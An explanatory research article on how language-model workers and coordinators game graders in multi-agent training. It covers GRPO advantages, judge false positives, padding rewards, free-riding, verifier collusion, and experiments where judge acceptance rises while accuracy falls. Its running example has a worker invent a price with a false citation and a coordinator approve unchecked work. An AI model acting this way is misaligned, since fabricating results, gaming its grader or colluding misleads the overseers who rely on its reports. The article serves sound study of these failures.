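# Reward hacking and collusion when a coordinator model grades the agents it directs

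## What does it mean for a model to grade the agents it directs?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as more than one agent, linked so that each can affect what the others do or know. In one common design, a single coordinator model (often called an "orchestrator" or "lead agent") splits a task, hands the parts to other agents, judges their work and builds the final result from it. These other agents are called workers, or "sub-agents".

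Suppose a city council asks such a system for a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The coordinator divides the question among three workers. One looks up what the buses cost, another how far they run in winter, and a third what happened in cities that have already switched. The coordinator grades each worker's draft, sends back any that fall short, and merges the rest into the report the council reads.

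Suppose the worker on costs finds no recent price, so it makes up a plausible one and cites a real tender document that doesn't contain it. The council sees only the merged report, so the coordinator is probably the last reader that could catch the made-up price, and it will do so only by opening the tender document.

### Assigning, grading and using

The coordinator does three jobs here, and because one model does them all, often in a single reply, they are easy to run together.

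Assigning means deciding which agent does what. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account of a Claude search feature, lists what a subagent needs from the lead agent: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Grading means giving a draft a score or a verdict of accept or reject. Using means deciding whether the draft goes into the final result.

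*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) formalizes how a coordinator assigns work and uses the results. At each step, the coordinator picks a worker and a subset of the outputs collected so far. The worker reads the task and that subset, then returns a new output. Each call has a cost, the number of calls is capped, and the coordinator may stop early. Once it stops, the collected outputs receive a task reward between 0 and 1. The coordinator can pass an output on or ignore it, but there is no separate step for grading workers, and the final reward comes from outside the coordinator.

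*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, also leaves grading off its list of orchestration decisions. It lists five: when to create a worker, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. But a coordinator probably has to judge how good the drafts are to combine them or to know that it has enough.

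Deployed systems differ in whether the lead agent or a separate grader judges the work. In Anthropic's research feature, the lead agent reads the findings, synthesises them and decides whether it needs more research, which amounts to an implicit grade on the whole batch. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a product with a separate grader. The developer writes a rubric, or list of criteria, and the grader applies it without seeing the agent's reasoning. One customer's writing service comes close to the bus example. A lead agent delegates the drafting to subagents, the grader scores each draft, and only drafts that score high enough go back to the user. Both accounts describe agents in use, not a training run in which the grades change the workers themselves.

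### What a grade does

If the coordinator accepts the draft with the invented price, one or more of three things can happen, depending on how the developers set up the system.

The grade can serve as a training reward. Training then adjusts the worker's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, to make drafts like this one more likely. The change carries over to later tasks, including ones unrelated to buses.

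The grade can also determine whose work the system uses. The invented price goes into the council's report, and a rival draft from a worker that reported finding no price does not. If the coordinator keeps a record of which workers delivered acceptable drafts, it may send more of the next job to the worker that invents prices, and the system's output will get worse even though none of its models has changed.

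Finally, agents can remember the grade as feedback. If a coordinator writes "good, precise figures with sources", every agent that later reads the comment has been told what to supply. Anthropic's managed agents have a memory of this kind, along with a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and edits the stored memories. The process is meant to pass on useful lessons, but it could also pass on lessons about what the grader rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists overfitting to a judge's phrasing among the failures of agents that improve themselves through feedback loops.

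It matters which of these effects an experiment tested, because a result about training on grades provides little evidence about a system that only selects drafts. A team that never trains its workers can still fill its reports with whatever its coordinator grades highly.

### What a judge can and cannot see

Any language model that scores another model's output is a judge, whether or not it also coordinates. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists the usual forms of judging as comparing two outputs, scoring one output, and writing a critique guided by a rubric. Results can differ between forms. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where a judge looks decisive when forced to choose between two answers but gives them nearly equal scores when rating them separately. A coordinator that must pick one of two drafts may therefore appear more certain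 than it is.

In one example of a rubric, Anthropic's developers had a judge check their research system's output for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. The judge returned a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail. The developers used this judge to evaluate the system, and it was separate from the lead agent that ran the searches.

A rubric can include accuracy as a criterion without giving the judge the facts needed to check it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judge reads a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and replies yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The experimenters have the reference answer, so they can measure true quality, which is how good the work is by a standard the judge does not see. They can also compute the judge's false-positive rate, the share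 of wrong answers that it accepts. A coordinator usually lacks the reference answer too. The council's coordinator delegated the question about bus prices because it didn't have them. Nobody else in the system has them either, so nobody can compute a false-positive rate.

Zhou (2026) points out in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible a candidate answer is rather than whether it is correct. Plausible answers are usually correct, but drafts like the cost worker's are plausible and wrong.

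Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the distance between the two as a "proxy gap". Write $r^*$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the reward that training actually uses, the proxy. The gap for a task $x$ and an output $y$ is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

An invented price that the coordinator accepts has $r^* = 0$ and $\tilde r = 1$, so the gap is −1. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to compression. A grade reduces everything that matters about a piece of work to one number, so very different pieces of work can get the same number, as with a valid proof and a fabricated argument in their example. This error is tolerable in ordinary use, but it becomes a target under training because fabricating an argument often takes less effort than proving a result. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation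 that a measure stops being a good measure once people or optimisers aim at it.

### How training reinforces an accepted mistake

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output, the output gets a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a model fitted to human preferences, a program that checks the answer, or an AI judge. When workers are trained on their coordinator's grades, the coordinator is an unusual AI judge because it also uses the work it grades.

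A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a single model on mathematics. There was no coordinator in that work, but the arithmetic is the same wherever the grades come from. The policy answers one question several times. The algorithm takes each answer's grade $r_i$, subtracts the group's average grade $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the grades spread:

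$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage measures an answer only against other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the cost worker attempts its subtask four times, and the coordinator accepts two of the attempts and rejects the other two. All four attempts answer the same question, whereas the three workers' drafts answer different ones.

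| Attempt | True quality | Grade | Grade minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price found in the tender document | right | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Invented price, plausible citation | wrong | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Price of a different kind of bus | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Price ten years out of date | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean grade is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. This gives advantages of ±1, while dividing by one less than the group size gives about ±0.87. Either way, the answer with the invented price gets the same advantage as the one with the real price, because the formula doesn't include true quality. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty graders in reinforcement learning, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.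 *DeepSeekMath* gives every token, or word fragment, in an answer that answer's advantage, so training reinforces the made-up figure and its false citation along with any honest searching the worker did first.

If the coordinator accepts only the invented price, the grades are 1, 0, 0, 0 and that answer's advantage rises to about +1.73. Training therefore reinforces a cheat most strongly on hard questions, where the honest attempts fail. If the coordinator accepts all four attempts, every advantage is zero and the worker learns nothing from the group, even if all four prices are invented. Once a worker has settled on a trick that reliably passes, training neither reinforces it further nor corrects it.

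An imperfect judge can still be useful. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of training that compares grades within a group. It finds that the direction of learning depends on one quantity, $J$, which is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. When $J$ is positive, training moves the policy towards right answers, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. When $J$ is zero the policy drifts, and when $J$ is negative it moves towards wrong answers. In the table, the judge accepts the one right answer and one of the three wrong ones, so $J$ is two thirds, well above zero.

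The trouble is that $J$ can change while the judge stays the same. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which strike wrong answers regardless of what is in them, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce the property. Take a coordinator that accepts 90% of right drafts and 40% of wrong ones, so that $J$ is 0.5. Let the worker discover that a citation to a tender document gets 95% of its wrong drafts accepted, and put one in every draft it gets wrong. $J$ is now −0.05, and the same training that used to improve the worker makes it worse. (The percentages are an illustration, not a measurement.)

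### Reward hacking and collusion

Reward hacking means raising the grade without raising true quality, or while lowering it. Wang and colleagues cite a narrower formal definition, under which hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy strictly lowers performance on the true objective. The wider definition suits graded teams better, because a worker whose grades rise while its accuracy stays the same already gives the coordinator a false picture of how the work is going. Neither definition requires the worker to intend anything. In the table, an update made one of the worker's answers more likely without the worker having to form a plan.

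Reward hacking can involve only one agent, whereas in collusion the grader and the agent it grades both gain from approvals that the work or the evidence does not justify. Collusion covers two different things. One is planned coordination, in which agents communicate to arrange the outcome. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), for example, two players use a secret channel to coordinate their bluffs in a game. A worker and a coordinator could in principle make such an agreement.

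Mutual approval can also arise without any deal. Suppose developers train the worker on the coordinator's grade and train the coordinator to deliver finished reports quickly. The worker then gains from whatever gets its drafts accepted, and the coordinator gains from accepting them, since a rejected draft means another round of work. Each adapts to the other without exchanging any message about cheating, and the coordinator accepts the invented price. Zhang uses "verifier collusion" for a related case, in which a judge and a policy from the same model family drift together until the judge's reward carries no information. That usage is looser because it does not require the judge to benefit.

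Collusion here does not require that the agents mean to cheat, partly because no one may be able to tell whether they do. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense, and that it is difficult even to detect collusion between agents, let alone separate the tacit kind from the explicit. A definition by effect avoids that problem but requires checking who gains. If the developers check the finished report against real prices and mark the coordinator down for errors, a coordinator that lets a false price through loses by it, so the worker has fooled the coordinator rather than colluded with it.

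Few published experiments train workers directly on grades from the coordinator that also uses their work, so much of what researchers know about grading comes from simpler setups, often one model and one separate judge. Grading can fail in four ways. A worker can fool the judge by learning what gets accepted instead of what is true. Workers can imitate the coordinator if it overrates drafts that resemble its own writing. The coordinator can approve work it has not checked, because checking takes effort and approval ends the task. Finally, an accepted cheat can spread when other agents copy it from shared work or the coordinator sends more tasks to the agent that uses it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) is about the spread of such cheats.

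## What are coordinators and workers rewarded for in today's trained systems?

Published methods for training a coordinator usually train only the coordinator, rewarding it when the team's final answer matches a known correct answer. None of the main published systems trains a worker on its coordinator's grade. A few come close, either by training the coordinator and workers together or by using the coordinator's criteria to choose which draft the team uses.

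### Who learns, and from what

In the simplest designs the coordinator has no drafts to grade. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) describes a coordinator with 7 billion parameters, trained to write a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction and lists which earlier outputs it may read. The workers are larger outside models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the training doesn't change them. The coordinator's reward is 0 for a plan that the software cannot parse, 0.5 for a valid plan that ends in a wrong answer, and 1 for a plan that ends in the known right answer.

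The Conductor writes its whole plan before any worker starts. In an extended version, it also reads the result, then either returns it or writes a new plan. In making that choice, the Conductor judges the workers' output, but training still scores the outcome against the known answer, so accepting a wrong result lowers its reward by half a point.

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian et al., 2025) trains a "puppeteer" policy that picks which agent acts next. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness on tasks with a known answer, and a quality score between 0 and 1 on open-ended tasks, minus a penalty for computation. A majority vote combines the agents' outputs, so the puppeteer affects the result by choosing agents, not by grading drafts.

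Sometimes a model checks the final answer. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter coordinator that can call search engines, code tools and other language models. GPT-5 judges whether the final answer matches the known one. The coordinator can also call GPT-5, so GPT-5 sometimes grades an answer it helped to write, though comparing that answer with a known one leaves little room for favouritism. Only correct answers earn a reward, which combines terms for accuracy, cost, speed and use of the tools the user prefers.

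*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) also rewards its coordinator, ParaManager, for matching a labelled answer. It adds separate rewards for correct formatting, parallel and varied tool calls, and efficiency. Because these rewards are added together, ParaManager can receive some reward for a well-formatted, parallel run that ends in a wrong answer.

The best-documented commercial system is Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trains only the coordinator. The workers are saved earlier versions of the model whose weights stay fixed, and the training treats their reports much like search results. Moonshot doesn't train the workers on the final answer because some of them may have done badly even when it is right, or well even when it is wrong.

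ARCANE is unusual in that its coordinator learns how to grade. Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, trained a "manager" to ask a client about their preferences and then write a rubric. The rubric gives a draft $y$ for task $x$ the score

$$\hat u(y \mid x) = \sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(c_j, x, y),$$

where $c_j$ is a criterion, $w_j$ its weight and $\nu_j$ a check that returns a number between 0 and 1. The manager learns from a set of 219 reference rubrics. The workers' parameters stay fixed, but the workers read the rubric in their instructions, and the system can use it to rank their drafts. The coordinator's grade can therefore decide whose work the team uses. Some of the checks are simple rules, such as a count of citations. A rule of that kind would give full marks to the worker in the bus example that cited a real tender document for a price it had made up.

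Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group, another Chinese company, came closest to the full arrangement in *From Delegation to Coordination*. They trained one model to act as both coordinator and worker, with a method called LEAD-RL. The same model, under different instructions, also checks each worker's report and sends it back if it lacks support, so it both grades the work and controls whether the team uses it. The reward comes from a separate judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which compares the final answer with the reference answer, rather than from that grade.

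Other systems train several agents together without assigning a coordinator any special part in the reward. Zhang lists MAGRPO among the methods that give every agent the same reward for the team's outcome, and *s³* (2026) gives this kind of shared reward to agents that send each other messages.

| System | Who learns | Main source of reward | What the coordinator's own judgement affects |
|---|---|---|---|
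| Conductor | Coordinator | Known answer | Whether to try another plan, in the extended version |
| Puppeteer | Coordinator | Known answer or quality score, minus cost | Which agent acts next |
| ToolOrchestra | Coordinator | GPT-5's comparison with the known answer | Which model or tool to call next |
| ParaManager | Coordinator | Labelled answer, plus extras | Which calls to make, and how many at once |
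| Agent Swarm (K2.5) | Coordinator | Outcome, plus two temporary extras | How to split the task and use the reports |
| ARCANE | Coordinator | Reference rubrics | Which draft ranks highest |
| LEAD-RL | Both | Judge with the reference answer | Which reports pass the check |
| MAGRPO | All agents | Shared team outcome | No separate coordinator reward |

### How Kimi's reward works

During training, Moonshot gives its coordinator the reward

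$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the two extra terms count.

The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ rewards the quality of the final result. Moonshot's training uses fixed rules to score tasks with checkable solutions. For general tasks it uses "generative reward models", which are judges in the sense used here, with several different rubrics so that no single one is easy to game. To raise $r_{\text{perf}}$ dishonestly, the coordinator has to get a bad result past the rule or the judge, which is much harder when the checker has the right answer.

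The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the coordinator for creating workers. Moonshot added it because coordinators tended to fall into "serial collapse", doing everything themselves. Training compares attempts at the same task, so a coordinator that never delegates can't learn whether delegating would have helped. The obvious way to exploit this term is to create workers that have nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and describes it as reward hacking.

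The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the coordinator for subtasks that workers complete, so the coordinator can no longer earn the full bonus by creating many workers with vague or impossible instructions. But it can still assign subtasks so trivial that workers always finish them.

Moonshot doesn't give numbers in its description of the reward, so the numbers in the table below are made up. In the table, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number of workers divided by ten, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of subtasks completed. The weights on both terms are 0.2 early in training and zero at the end.

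| What the coordinator does | $r_{\text{perf}}$ | $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | $r_{\text{finish}}$ | Reward early | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three real subtasks, all finished, right answer | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Does the work itself and adds ten trivial subtasks, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Works alone, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
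| Ten vague subtasks, none finished, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Early in training, the extra terms encourage delegation, as Moonshot intends, because real delegation gets a higher reward than working alone. But padding the team with useless workers gets the highest reward. If every attempt at a question fails, an attempt in which the coordinator created ten useless workers gets a higher reward than one in which it worked alone, so training reinforces the padding. Moonshot therefore reduces the weights on both terms to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the coordinator is rewarded only for the outcome.

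Setting the weights to zero removes the reward for padding but doesn't penalize it, so the padded and honest attempts in the last column earn the same reward. Padding learned early in training could therefore persist unless something else penalizes it.

One candidate is Moonshot's limit on "critical steps", which counts only the longest branch of parallel work. Suppose the coordinator uses one step to start three workers, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps. That stage counts as 11 critical steps, although the team took 21. Splitting the ten-step job into two five-step jobs lowers the count to 7, so useful division helps the coordinator stay within the limit. Adding five workers that take one step each doesn't change the count. The limit therefore gives the coordinator no reason to pad, but it also doesn't penalize padding that stays off the longest branch. Moonshot's wider training includes a reward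 for staying within a token budget, which might discourage padding if workers' tokens count towards it.

Moonshot's own text describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for creating workers. Zhang reads it as a reward for real speedup over doing the steps one at a time, but I would trust Moonshot's text over a secondary account.

A coordinator could also game a speedup reward. Wu and colleagues measure speedup as total steps divided by critical steps, and warn that redundant workers can inflate it. If one worker does a ten-step job, the total and the critical path are both 11 steps, so the ratio is 1. If three workers each do the same job in parallel, the critical path stays at 11 steps but the total rises to 31 and the ratio to about 2.8, even though the extra workers add nothing.

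Running more workers at once may not save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as coordinators and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but its time saving was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The benchmark compares finished models, so it can't show whether Kimi's training reward caused this.

### Eight kinds of reward and five ways to exploit them

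Zhang sorts the rewards in multi-agent training into eight families. Agents can share one reward for the team's outcome, or each can earn a reward for its own outcome or for how well it fills a role such as planner or critic. Three more families score individual steps, tool calls, and messages, with the messages evaluated by a judge or by the outcome of a debate. Orchestration rewards, such as Kimi's two extra terms, depend on how the coordinator organises the work. Most of the larger systems use the eighth family, a mixture of the others. In every mixture Zhang reviewed, the developers set the weights by hand.

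The survey also describes five ways agents exploit these rewards. Zhang writes that researchers have directly measured at least two of them but doesn't say which, so the evidence for each must be checked separately.

Moonshot says it designed against useless parallel work, the padding described above, but does not report how often it occurred. Free-riding, where an agent contributes little but still collects the team's reward, is a long-standing problem in research on cooperating agents. Zhang argues that it also applies to language models, and the experiment by Wu and colleagues, described below, provides related numbers.

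Agents pad their messages when a judge scores what they write to each other and gives longer messages higher scores. Zhang reports this padding in debate-style systems but does not say how often it happens.

The concern about needless tool calls rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. If each successful call earns a reward, more calls earn more. Zhang cites two systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, that tie the tool reward to the final outcome for this reason. This may not be enough to prevent needless calls. In the formula that Su and colleagues use, a right answer earns more if the coordinator called the user's preferred tool more often than in its other attempts. An extra call that adds nothing can therefore increase the reward if the user cares little about cost and time. This is an inference from the formula, not an observed behaviour.

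The fifth is verifier collusion, the drift between a judge and a policy from the same model family. Zhang does not measure this drift and notes that most of the proposed remedies detect it but do not prevent it.

### Free-riding and the problem of credit

Suppose the developers of the council's bus system train all three workers on one shared reward, given when the final report is right. The worker assigned to winter range returns a page of generalities, so the coordinator looks up the range instead, and the report comes out right. All three workers get the same positive advantage, so training makes the winter-range worker more likely to return generalities again.

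Honest searching should still earn a higher average reward over many runs, because it makes a correct report more likely, but the difference can be hard to detect. Suppose a proper search by this worker raises the team's success rate from 60% to 62%. The average reward then differs by 0.02, while the reward in any single run has a standard deviation of about 0.49. It would take about 1,200 runs with the search and 1,200 without it for the difference to be even as large as its standard error. If the developers also penalize workers for using time or tokens, idling may earn a higher average reward than searching.

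The credit assignment problem is to decide which part of a team's work earned the result. It gets harder as tasks get longer, because one final reward has to cover more decisions. One remedy is to estimate what each agent added, for instance by comparing the team's results with and without its contribution. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only C3 explicitly estimates what a single message contributed.

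Wu and colleagues try a cheaper remedy. During training, a judge labels each worker's report helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge sees the question, the reference answer, the worker's instructions, its report and the evidence it found, but not whether the team succeeded. If $A$ is the team's advantage, the worker gets

$$g(c,A) = \begin{cases} \max(A,0) & \text{if the report is helpful,} \\ A & \text{if it is neutral,} \\ \min(A,0) & \text{if it is harmful,} \end{cases}$$

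which the method then scales so that runs with many workers don't dominate. A worker that invents a price gets no credit when the team succeeds despite it, and a worker that finds the real price takes no blame when the coordinator ignores it. The label can only block credit or blame that the team's result has already produced. A worker that fools this judge therefore still earns nothing unless the team does better than average.

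Wu and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. All three started from the same model, which had already learned from example runs.

| Training | Right answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Coordinator only, workers frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both, shared team credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
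| Both, credit filtered by the judge | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Under shared credit, the proportion of helpful reports fell by about six percentage points and the proportion of harmful ones rose slightly. One would expect this if training rewarded workers for successes they hadn't contributed to, but it doesn't show that any worker learned to idle. Part of the improvement from filtering may be a better fit to the judge, because the labels in the table come from the same kind of judgement that the filtered workers trained on. The accuracy gap between filtered and shared credit is 2.5 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, assuming the two runs are independent.

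The judge in this experiment has the reference answer, which a working coordinator doesn't. If the coordinator graded by its own opinion instead, each worker would get a clearer signal about what the coordinator rates highly, which may not be what helped the team. In Zhang's more general account of this trade-off, a reward that adds up scores for the outcome, the steps, the tool calls and a judge's opinion gives the policy four scores to raise, and only the outcome score is based on known facts. Zhang also notes that methods with many such scores tend to report smaller gains than methods with few, but treats this as a hypothesis because the studies aren't directly comparable.

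### What the laboratories have disclosed

In Zhang's survey, which covers material up to May 4, 2026, Kimi's is the only commercial system whose developers explicitly disclosed training the coordinator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, gave the same account for K2.6 as for K2.5. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, sums up the design as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". In its July launch post for the newer K3 model, Kimi (2026) describes an analysis of gravitational-wave data that used more than 20 workers at once, but does not explain how the company trained the model to direct them.

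Moonshot's description of the K2.5 reward leaves out several important details: the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, how quickly they fall, and what decides whether a worker has completed its subtask. If a program decides, $r_{\text{finish}}$ simply counts completed subtasks, but if the coordinator decides, it earns a bonus for approving its workers' reports, at least until the bonus's weight reaches zero.

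Academic and commercial systems also differ in scale. According to Zhang, most academic methods train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, whereas Moonshot reports up to 1,500 steps and 100 workers for K2.5, and up to 4,000 steps and 300 workers for K2.6. Credit is harder to assign in longer runs, so academic results may understate how hard this is in commercial systems.

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel. The public material that Zhang reviewed describes how these products work, but not whether either company trains its models to work in teams. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either company has ever used a lead agent's verdict on another agent's work as a training reward.

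## What happens when a model is trained to please a model judge?

Several research groups have trained a single model on grades from a single judge model, which only scores the answers and doesn't go on to use them as a coordinator would. In most of these simpler experiments, the grades rose while the true quality of the answers stayed level or fell.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

A judge without the reference answer scores answers on plausibility, so it accepts some of the policy's wrong answers even before training begins. An update that rewards one of these makes the policy produce more answers like it in the next round of attempts.

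*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a study by Haosen Wang, gives an example. Before reinforcement learning, a small policy answered a word problem about a city's population twice, giving 7,000 and 14,500. The right answer was 12,000. The judge rejected the first answer and accepted the second, with a score of 0.32 out of 1. After 22 training steps, the policy answered 1,550, which is further from the truth than either earlier one, and the judge scored it 0.68.

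Gao, Schulman and Hilton described a related pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As they trained policies against a learned reward, that reward kept rising, but scores from a separate "gold-standard" model rose and then fell.

Zhou measured how far a model judge's acceptance rate can diverge from accuracy. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and then trained on pairs of one answer it had accepted and one it had rejected. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known correct answer, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The widening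 gap therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

The size of the gap follows from three numbers. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$ of all answers, so its acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am.$$

With accuracy at 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.9, the first term is 0.72, and the second is close to zero if the judge rarely rejects correct answers. The gap cannot exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong, so a policy that is nearly always right can gain little by hacking. When Zhou let the policies reason step by step, their accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap shrank to 9–13 points. By the same logic, a worker can gain the most from fooling its coordinator on subtasks it usually fails.

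The judge in this experiment could solve 93% of the problems on its own, so their difficulty does not explain why it accepted wrong answers. It accepted 72% of the wrong answers it saw even when instructed to recompute the answer, but about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Zhou's policy and judge were the same model. In October 2026, Haosen Wang reported training policies against separate judges, in enough combinations to compare the judges.

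The two policies are open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each first learned from 2,000 worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The smaller policy then solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one 61%. The eight judges are Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang paired the smaller policy with seven of them and the larger with five, and kept the judges' parameters fixed.

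At each step, the policy attempted eight problems eight times, and GRPO updated it using the judge's scores. The reward was a number between 0 and 1 that reflected how strongly the judge's verdict leaned towards "yes". Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps.

Judges differ in how strict they are, so Wang gave each pairing its own acceptance threshold. The threshold was the score at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. Wang then tracked the "fooled fraction",

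$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate and FPR₀ its value before training. The fraction starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.265 to 0.86, for example, $h$ is 0.595 divided by 0.735, or about 0.81.

The table below also gives each judge's AUC before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy and acceptance are measured on the held-out problems, before training and at step 150. The final false-positive rate is an average over steps 101 to 150.

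| Policy | Judge | AUC | Accuracy | Acceptance | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
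| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 61% → 47% | not recorded | 55% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 54% → 91% |
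| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any pairing, even at its best checkpoint. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 25% while acceptance went from 57% to 91%, which would have made the policy look very good at these problems to someone who saw only the verdicts.

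In the same pairing, $J$ fell sharply although the judge did not change. $J$ is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Before training, the judge accepted 80% of right answers and 26.5% of wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.54. By the end, it accepted 86% of wrong answers, so $J$ could be at most 0.14 even if it accepted every right one.

The wrong answers that were accepted look like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the most accurate in the study, scored this answer 0.82 and accepted it.

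Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the judge had accepted but the scoring program had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan (such as a missing step) in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. In the eleven pairings that Wang ran first, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't, so the policies had not learned to pad their answers.

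A developer who tracked accuracy on the training problems could also have been misled. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, that accuracy rose from 24% to 39%. During training, a policy samples its attempts at random, so it often fails problems that it would solve by choosing the most probable word each time. Training made the samples more consistent. After 50 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 points when the policy sampled its answers, but by less than half a point when it chose the most probable word each time.

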